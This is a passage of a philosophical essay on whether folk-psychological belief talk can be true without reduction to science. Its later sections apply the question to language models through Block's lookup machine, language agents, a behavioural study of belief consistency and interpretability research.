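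One objection is that there are too many patterns. We can divide almost any set of data into pattern and noise in countless ways, and Dennett admits that our choice may depend on our purposes. He describes two people who both predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella well over many years. They attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her, and in an important case they disagree about what she will do. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them is right, even after she acts, because each interpreter can count an occasional failure as noise.

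Davidson thought that such differences were harmless, like the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius. But Ella's interpreters make conflicting predictions, whereas a temperature reading leads to the same predictions in either scale. If Dennett is right about Ella, a real pattern supports only the attributions of belief that all the good interpretations share. These probably include Anna's belief that someone was knocking.

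### Baker's rejection of the contest

Dennett still judges folk psychology by how well it predicts, so a better predictor could in principle replace it. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker denies that it competes with science. In *The myth of folk psychology* (1995), she finds it plausible that a serious scientific psychology will not vindicate beliefs, but she thinks eliminativists are wrong to conclude from this that there are no beliefs. In her view, their inference assumes that everyday psychology is a rough theory of the same things that scientific psychologists study.

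Baker (1999), in *What is this thing called 'commonsense psychology'?*, gives examples of what commonsense psychology is for: Jack went to the store because he wanted some ice cream, and Jill was afraid that she would be late because she thought the meeting began at four. Jill's friends can explain why she is hurrying without needing or offering a theory of her brain.

Baker blames the opposing view on the assumption, shared by eliminativists and many defenders of belief, that beliefs must be brain states if they exist. Both groups therefore look to neuroscience to confirm that beliefs exist. In *Practical Realism writ large*, she traces this assumption to the wider view that science determines what we can know to be real. Quine, who held a version of that view, took beliefs to be unreal if the strict scientific account leaves them out. Baker would infer only that the account does not cover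 everything.

On her view, folk psychology could be absent from science without being marginal in any way that matters. Her position is persuasive about Jill, but less so as a guarantee that science can never conflict with what we say about people. Saying that Jack went to the store because he wanted ice cream rules out some other explanations, such as a seizure or a hypnotist's command, and a neurologist might discover that one of these is true. So folk psychology can have its own purpose and still sometimes answer the same question as a science.

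### Restrictive materialism

Restrictive materialists accept more of Churchland's criticism than Baker does, but they think folk psychology will keep a place in science. They hold that people have applied the concepts of belief and desire too widely, and that these concepts explain little about dreams or mental illness. They expect the concepts to survive in a smaller domain, the part of life in which people understand themselves and one another.

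They argue for this by comparing psychology with physics. Many people act as if a thrown ball carried an inner push that gradually runs out. Physicists can ignore this idea because they study how balls move, not how people think they move. Psychologists can't ignore it, because they have to explain how people think, and also how people believe thinking works. If everyone interprets everyone else in terms of beliefs and desires, and acts on those interpretations, a complete psychology must mention this.

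Restrictive materialists add that the habit seems to be universal. Children of the Baka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, come to understand much as Western children do that other people can have false beliefs. Explanations of behaviour vary far more. The Lohorung of Nepal, for example, refer to beliefs and desires but explain much of what people do by spirits and ancestors. Restrictive materialists therefore expect beliefs and desires to last, but not the principles in which Westerners use them.

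Children also don't seem to learn about beliefs as they might learn any other theory. In one experiment, someone puts an object in a cupboard and leaves the room, and another person then moves it to a trunk. The child has to say where the first person will look for it. In a second version, someone photographs the object before it is moved, and the child has to say where it will be in the photograph. Autistic children have tended to answer correctly about the photograph but not about the person. This suggests that understanding beliefs depends partly on a specialized ability, which would make folk psychology harder to replace than Churchland supposes.

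None of this shows that beliefs exist, since people everywhere could share a mistake. Restrictive materialists compare beliefs with witches. A psychologist who wants to explain why villagers burned a woman has to mention witches, even if she thinks there aren't any. But the explanation is that the villagers *believed* the woman was a witch, and if the psychologist accepts it, she accepts that there are beliefs. If she doesn't, she needs only the concept of belief, just as she needs only the concept of a witch, and folk psychology could still be false. So restrictive materialism makes a stronger case for keeping the *concept* of belief in science than for the truth of what people say with it.

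### Whether a true causal explanation can be dispensable

One objection is that folk psychology can't be both true and absent from science. If Anna's belief caused her to go to the door, a science of behaviour that leaves out beliefs seems to omit a cause, and so to be incomplete.

An explanation can be true and causal even if scientists could predict the same event without it, because they can leave out one description of a cause without leaving out the cause. If talk of Anna's belief redescribes activity in her brain, as Kirk thinks, a neuroscientist who traces that activity has not missed any cause of her action, even without mentioning the belief. If Kim's exclusion argument succeeds, however, an irreducible belief causes nothing, and the everyday explanation is false rather than marginal.

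It is harder to see how folk psychology could be merely provisional. If the belief caused Anna to get up, that will still be true when neuroscientists have a more detailed explanation. If it didn't, the everyday explanation was never correct, however useful it was. A better explanation can make an older one less interesting, as happened with the solubility of sugar, but it can't change what caused Anna to get up.

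Folk psychology could be lawless and still be true and describe real causes, as Davidson's view of mental events allows. For Dennett, a reliable pattern is enough to make it true. If "lawless" means only that folk psychology has no strict laws, then most sciences other than physics are lawless too, and it would be odd to call biology marginal.

Science would lose some explanations, though, if it left beliefs out altogether. Suppose that on different days Anna hears a knock, hears the bell, gets a message saying "I'm outside", and sees a shadow under the door. Each time she goes to look. The signals reach her brain by different routes, and a neuroscientist might predict her movements correctly in each case, but would also want to know why four such different events had the same result. The everyday explanation is that each made her think someone was there.

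If neuroscientists have their own term for what the four cases share, and it applies to roughly the same cases as the everyday phrase, they have taken a step towards reducing folk psychology. Without one, they can predict each case but can't state the generalisation. This is Wimsatt's point that a theory is hard to do without when it is hard to translate. Neuroscientists could avoid the loss by finding better generalisations that divide up the cases differently. Churchland expects them to, but if the new divisions left nothing in Anna that even resembled a belief, folk psychology would be false instead of marginal.

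Folk psychology is therefore most likely to be both true and absent from a science when its researchers don't ask what such cases have in common. Physiologists can study how nerves move muscles without asking this, but psychologists who want to know why people open their doors can hardly avoid it.

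## Whether mental-state talk about AI systems can be true without reduction

Neuroscientists can't yet trace everything that happens in Anna's brain between a knock and her getting up. Engineers can trace everything that happens in a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they can read every number in it at every step. People who use chatbots also say that one thinks the meeting is on Tuesday or wants to finish a task, but nobody has derived such statements from this complete lower-level account.

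### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Strawberry" may consist of the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. It has weights and activations like those in the small networks that Ramsey, Stich and Garon built, but it often has billions of weights. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations depend on the text.

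After the last layer, every token in the vocabulary has a score. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability of token i is

P(i) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the vocabulary contains only "Paris", "London" and "Rome", with scores of 5, 2 and 1. Their probabilities are then 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. The program picks a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

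Engineers train the program on a huge amount of text so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. They usually train a chatbot further, using a second model that estimates which replies people prefer.

### What "only predicting tokens" could mean

People often argue that a language model believes nothing because it only predicts tokens. They could mean that talk of beliefs does not reduce to the mechanism that predicts tokens, or that this mechanism rules beliefs out.

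Talk of AI systems' beliefs may well be irreducible to descriptions of their weights and activations. Two models that both output "The meeting is on Tuesday" may share no pattern of weights or activations that a bridge principle could link to that belief. This wouldn't show that neither model has the belief, just as the physical differences between coins and cheques don't show that nobody has money.

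To show that a language model's mechanism rules out beliefs, one has to name something that belief requires and the model lacks. "It predicts tokens" does not do this, because it describes what the program produces but not how it produces it. Suppose Anna is asked to guess the next word of unfinished sentences. Given "The capital of Australia is", she says "Canberra" because she believes that Canberra is the capital, so she is predicting words by using her beliefs.

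Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, make a similar point about training. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is doing arithmetic, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is doing logic. A model might get these right by a shortcut rather than by reasoning, but "next-token prediction" describes both equally well, so the description is no reason to think that the model takes the shortcut.

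"It is only multiplying numbers" describes a chatbot's mechanism, but a similar remark applies to Anna, whose neurons only pass signals to one another. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that anyone who denies that chatbots have beliefs on this ground must either also deny that humans have them or explain why the two cases differ. Someone who accepts Kim's exclusion argument could consistently say that irreducible beliefs cause nothing in humans or chatbots, but that is no special reason to doubt that chatbots have them.

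### The debunkers' best case

A better argument against the view that language models have beliefs is based on the source of their sentences. When Anna says that her street floods in winter, the best explanation is normally that she believes it. But a model is trained on many sentences by people who had beliefs. If it produces a similar sentence, those people's beliefs may be enough to explain it, without supposing that the model has any.

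The argument that a model learned its sentences from human text shows only that they are poor evidence for beliefs, not that the model has none. Grzankowski and colleagues find the argument plausible for reports of conscious experience, since a program that had learned from such reports could produce them without having any experiences. They find it less convincing about belief. Learning from human text is compatible with anything a model says, so we can't use it to predict what the model will say next. If we suppose instead that a model can work out what people believe, we can predict that it will handle new stories in which someone looks for an object in the wrong place.

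However, a debunker can say more precisely that the model matches familiar wording. If so, the model should fail when familiar wording describes unfamiliar facts. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon says of his injured son, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died.

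People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. A failure can also have a cause that has little to do with reasoning. For example, models that have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" receive the word as three tokens rather than ten letters. These replies are fair for isolated errors, but Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a bad enough pattern of errors would count against a model. Each model has to be checked for such a pattern, because we can learn little about a newer model from an older one's errors.

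Emily Bender and colleagues argued differently in 2021 that a model's text is not "grounded in communicative intent" or in any model of the world or of the reader's mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They did identify something that belief or understanding might require. The philosopher Hilary Putnam supported a similar idea with the example of an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand. The ant has never seen Churchill, and its line doesn't by itself represent him.

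But the ant's line is an accident, whereas a model outputs "Canberra" because of what people have written about Canberra. Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that a program could learn to represent what writers believe, because doing so would help it predict what they will write. Whether any particular model does this is an empirical question. It is also disputed whether understanding requires a history of conversation.

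A debunker can use this reply to argue that a model may represent many people's beliefs and have none of its own. If it represents what writers believe, it will continue a flat-earth pamphlet as readily as an astronomy textbook. This objection is harder to answer by argument alone, because it depends on whether a model's answers are consistent when nobody has assigned it a role.

### Block's look-up machine

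Ned Block argued in 1981 that behaving in the right way is not enough, at least for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason. If it were enough for belief, the claim that a machine has beliefs would be easy to defend, because no discovery about the machine's workings could count against it.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block first gives his opponents the best definition he can, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He doesn't let human judges decide whether a system is intelligent, because they are easy to fool. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might answer, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk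 to it in private.

Block then describes the machine now known as Blockhead, which meets the definition. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. Whenever someone types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The list is finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. The machine would reply as sensibly as a person does, but its programmers would have done all the thinking behind its replies.

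Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He denies that this is prejudice in favour of human brains. Suppose we trade with Martians, read their journals and enjoy their films, and then find that their minds work differently from ours. Perhaps one species reasons directly in sentences of its everyday language, while the other first translates them into an artificial language with simpler rules. It would be absurd to conclude that the Martians were never intelligent. On Block's view, many mechanisms are compatible with intelligence, but looking up replies in a stored table is not.

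Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is not intelligent but thinks this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. He compares it to a man who woos someone with romantic lines a friend whispers to him. The comparison is good, but it doesn't make the source of the words irrelevant. We stop crediting the man with the poetry when we find out about the friend, and we would learn about the machine's table in a similar way.

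A language model can't be a machine of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

possible texts of only 100 tokens. Most of these are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too numerous to store. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it has to produce most of its replies by some more general method. That method might not amount to thinking, and the model may still have memorised answers to common questions, as the riddle about the surgeon suggests. But Block's reason for denying that the look-up machine thinks does not apply to the model as a whole.

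### Kirk on robots

Robert Kirk has written about robots for decades, including a 1986 paper, *Sentience, causation and some robots*, listed on PhilPeople. In *Robots, zombies and us*, Kirk (2017) asks whether robots could be genuinely intelligent. He defends a version of functionalism, so what a robot is made of should not matter in itself. The book's contents list includes a chapter titled "Behaviour is not enough", so he agrees with Block on that general point.

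His "basic package" of capacities explains how he can hold both views. Block's machine would lack the package however well it talked, because its programmers assessed every situation and chose every reply in advance.

According to Perna, Kirk discusses robots among the "indeterminate cases", along with bees, embryos and people with surgically separated brain hemispheres. A chatbot seems to belong there too. It retains and uses information from earlier in a conversation, but it is less clear that it has goals or starts anything on its own. A program that makes plans and acts on them for days comes closer to doing both.

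Kirk's strict implication thesis doesn't settle these cases, because it covers only true mental statements. To find out whether any mental statements are true of a machine, we need an account of what a belief is.

### Theories of belief applied to language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review the main accounts in *AI Wellbeing*. They concentrate on *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with files where the model records observations, goals and plans.

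Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records the agent's observations, in English, in a file called the memory stream. It then uses a language model to pick out the important memories, draw general conclusions from them and plan the day. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It visited all the other residents, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into its plans.

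| Theory | What belief or desire requires | Does a language agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Dispositions to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as the behaviour of a rational agent with those beliefs and desires | Yes |
| Representationalism | Inner states with content and causal powers, which largely follow folk psychology's generalisations | Yes |
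| Functionalism based on everyday platitudes | States that play the roles described in the platitudes | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | States that play the roles scientists discover in human minds | Perhaps not |
| Wide dispositionalism | The right dispositions, including dispositions to have conscious experiences | At most a borderline case, if it has no experiences |
| Hedonic theory of desire | A disposition to feel pleasure when it seems that one has what one wants | No desires, if it feels nothing |

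The answers in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because on these theories almost any internal mechanism is compatible with belief. Block's machine could then count as having beliefs, at least those that show up in conversation. Someone who thinks the machine believes nothing has a reason to want a stricter theory.

Representationalism is stricter, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the English sentences in an agent's memory meet Fodor's conditions, because they have content and affect what the agent does. The agent's memories would also satisfy Ramsey, Stich and Garon's requirement that beliefs be separable, because a programmer could delete the sentence about the party and leave all the others in place, which nobody can do with a memory in Anna's brain.

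A diary also contains meaningful sentences, though, and diaries don't believe anything. The difference must lie in how the language model uses the agent's sentences. If an agent's file contained a sentence saying that it wanted to hold a party, but the agent never did anything about a party, the sentence would not be a desire. Fodor also requires folk psychology's generalisations to be largely true of the system. The party illustrates this, but it is a single case, and researchers would need systematic tests to show that the generalisations hold this widely.

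The agent's mental states also come unusually close to being reducible. We can write what looks like one of Kim's local bridge principles: "This agent wants to hold a party if and only if its memory contains the sentence 'You desire to hold a party.'" But to derive what the agent will do, we would also need a law linking that sentence to its actions, and nobody has such a law for the language model that produces them. The verdicts in the table therefore concern whether the mechanism is compatible with belief, and don't depend on a reduction.

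Psychofunctionalists could argue that a language agent has no beliefs because it works so differently from a human being. The same argument would rule out beliefs in Block's Martians, who seem to be clear cases of believers. If we count the Martians as believers, a difference from human psychology is not enough to exclude a machine. We would have to say which difference matters, as Block does with the lookup table.

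### Modest inflationism

Grzankowski and colleagues use *inflationism* to mean the view that at least some mental descriptions of language models are appropriate. They hold a modest version of it. They treat people's readiness to say that chatbots believe and want things as evidence about what words like "believe" mean, but they accept that further findings could defeat this evidence. They also limit their version to mental states that we can understand in undemanding terms, such as beliefs, desires and knowledge.

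They claim that if a model satisfies a plausible account of belief, we may say that it has beliefs, provided that we make clear what we mean. They don't claim that Fodor's account, or any other undemanding one, is correct. A critic could object that they have made their view true by definition. If "having beliefs" means satisfying Fodor's conditions, then any model that satisfies them has beliefs in that sense.

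They answer that Fodor's conditions pick out a real kind of mental state, which they call F-belief. Human beliefs may involve more, such as emotion or self-awareness. For example, people tend to feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe. A model might have F-beliefs without this discomfort, and those F-beliefs would still be mental states.

F-beliefs would make everyday talk about a model true only if they count as beliefs in the everyday sense. They might differ from human beliefs and still be beliefs, just as nephrite and jadeite are different minerals but both are jade. Or they might only resemble beliefs, as fool's gold resembles gold. The jade comparison seems better if F-beliefs do what Anna's neighbour relies on when he explains her behaviour. When he says that she opened the windows because she thought there was a gas leak, he isn't saying anything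 about how she would feel if someone contradicted her.

The appeal to what people naturally say is weaker. Engineers train chatbots on human writing and then train them further to please human readers, so we would expect people to find them humanlike whether or not they had beliefs. ELIZA, a far simpler program, had the same effect. Modest inflationism is better as a defence than as positive evidence. It gives us reason to think that the usual arguments don't rule out language models having beliefs, but the claim that some models have F-beliefs is, as its defenders say, a working hypothesis.

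### One number behind sixteen answers

If a model has a belief about something, its answers to different questions about that thing should fit together. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used three kinds of case, with 500 of each:

- **Patients.** The model reads a real person's medical and social details, and the unknown is whether the person has chronic kidney disease.
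- **Games of Werewolf.** In this game, players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads what one player could see, and the unknown is whether a particular opponent is a werewolf.
- **Experiments in social science.** The model reads about two conditions of a survey experiment, and the unknown is which one had the higher average result.

They asked sixteen separate questions about each case, requesting one probability, two judgements on a five-step scale, and thirteen decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

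Twelve of the decisions came in groups of three that should have the same answer. Consider a bet that wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. If the probability of disease is p, the average gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when

p > 1 / (r + 1)

With r = 2, the bet is worth taking if the disease is more than one-third likely. The threshold is the same if the instruction is to screen anyone whose chance of disease is at least 33.3 per cent, or to treat a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary test.

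Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all sixteen answers in each case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. The chance of a "yes" to a given decision depends on z through the equation

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z))

where P is the chance of a "yes". They estimated α and β for each question from one set of cases and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a "yes" more likely. Take invented values of α = 5.5 and β = 4. The chance of a "yes" is then about 4 per cent when z is 0.1, 50 per cent when z is about 0.2, and 89 per cent when z is 0.3. A model like this would act almost as if it had a fixed threshold of 0.2.

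To test the idea, the researchers took new cases, worked out the hidden number z from some of a model's answers, and used it to predict the others. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number barely changed the predictions.

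For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The strongest model also came close to using the thresholds in its instructions, however Smolin and Wilder phrased them. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

These results concern how useful it is to attribute beliefs to the models. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of them and still deny that the models have beliefs. The study provides no evidence about reduction, because it used only the models' answers. It bears on whether the models really have beliefs only if we add a theory of belief. For an interpretationist, having beliefs consists in being predictable in this way, and the shared number is a real pattern in Dennett's sense. For a representationalist,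 successful predictions are evidence of an inner state but not proof of one.

A medical risk calculator would pass the test, though few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. It computes one number for each patient and recommends screening above some threshold, so a single hidden number would predict its recommendations perfectly. But the calculator can't apply that estimate to a bet, a vote or a new instruction in English. The best models could apply theirs in these ways, and Smolin and Wilder could still predict their answers well from equations fitted to other kinds of case and other wordings. This is more like what we expect of a believer. However, Block's machine would pass even this broader test if its stored conversations were those of a sensible person, so no test of answers alone can exclude a mechanism like his.

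The study also helps answer the objection that a model has no beliefs of its own. When given no one to imitate, the strongest models gave coherent answers, which would be surprising if each answer came from a different imagined writer. But it is unclear what holds the beliefs. In a further experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain and gave five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case was associated with which piece of reasoning preceded them.

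The same model can produce different statements about the same patient in different conversations. People also change their minds, but one person doesn't usually reach two different conclusions about the same question at once. "The model believes that the patient is ill" could be true of one conversation and false of another, and perhaps neither true nor false of the weights that they share.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

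Other researchers look directly at the activations. One method is to train a *probe*, a simple formula that uses a model's activations to estimate, for instance, whether the statement the model is processing is true. A successful probe shows that the activations carry this information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor can tell someone's age from an X-ray, although the bones don't use that information.

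To find out whether an internal state has effects, researchers have to change it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that a group of activation patterns associated with Texas was active when it did so. When they replaced this group with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

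This result bears on compatibility because a representationalist requires inner states that have content and affect behaviour, and the Texas pattern seems to be such a state. The result also counts against the claim that everything a model has stored is too mixed together for one part to act without the rest. It goes only a little way towards reduction, since it concerns a few steps in one model and doesn't yield any of folk psychology's generalisations.

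However, the Texas pattern isn't obviously a belief. Someone can believe that Dallas is in Texas, but "Texas" on its own is neither true nor false. The same pattern might also be active when the model is writing a story, answering a question or describing someone else's mistake. To find a belief, researchers would have to find a representation of the whole proposition and determine whether the model accepts it, wants it to be true or is merely considering it.

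In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes interpreting a model's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes, because this is the main way we understand one another. Much existing work instead explains what a model does by its circuits or the concepts it represents. One central challenge, which he calls *thought logging*, is to build a system that records a model's relevant attitudes over time. The log might show that the model now thinks a file is missing, has the goal of finding it, and assigns a probability of 0.7 to its being in another folder.

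Chalmers considers current methods such as probes and reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Written reasoning already consists of propositions, but a model may write down steps that had little to do with its answer. A useful log would have to describe what produced the answer.

A successful log would make it much harder to say that the mechanism rules out beliefs. It would also link activations to attitudes, but these links might be the one-way kind that Kirk needs, where a certain pattern is enough for a certain belief in a certain model. Other models, or the same model after more training, could have the same belief with a different pattern. Researchers could then reliably read beliefs from a machine without being able to derive folk psychology from its mechanism.

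The lack of a log would not by itself refute talk of beliefs, because the attitudes might be there in a form that nobody had learned to recognise. Researchers would learn more by combining the two kinds of study. They could look for activations that match the number z in Smolin and Wilder's equations, raise or lower them, and ask all sixteen questions again. If the stated probability, the bets and the decisions all moved together, the model would have one inner state that does much of what a belief does. If each answer depended on a separate pathway and changing one did not affect the others, the number would still be useful for prediction, but it would be wrong to say that the model took the bet because it thought the patient was ill.
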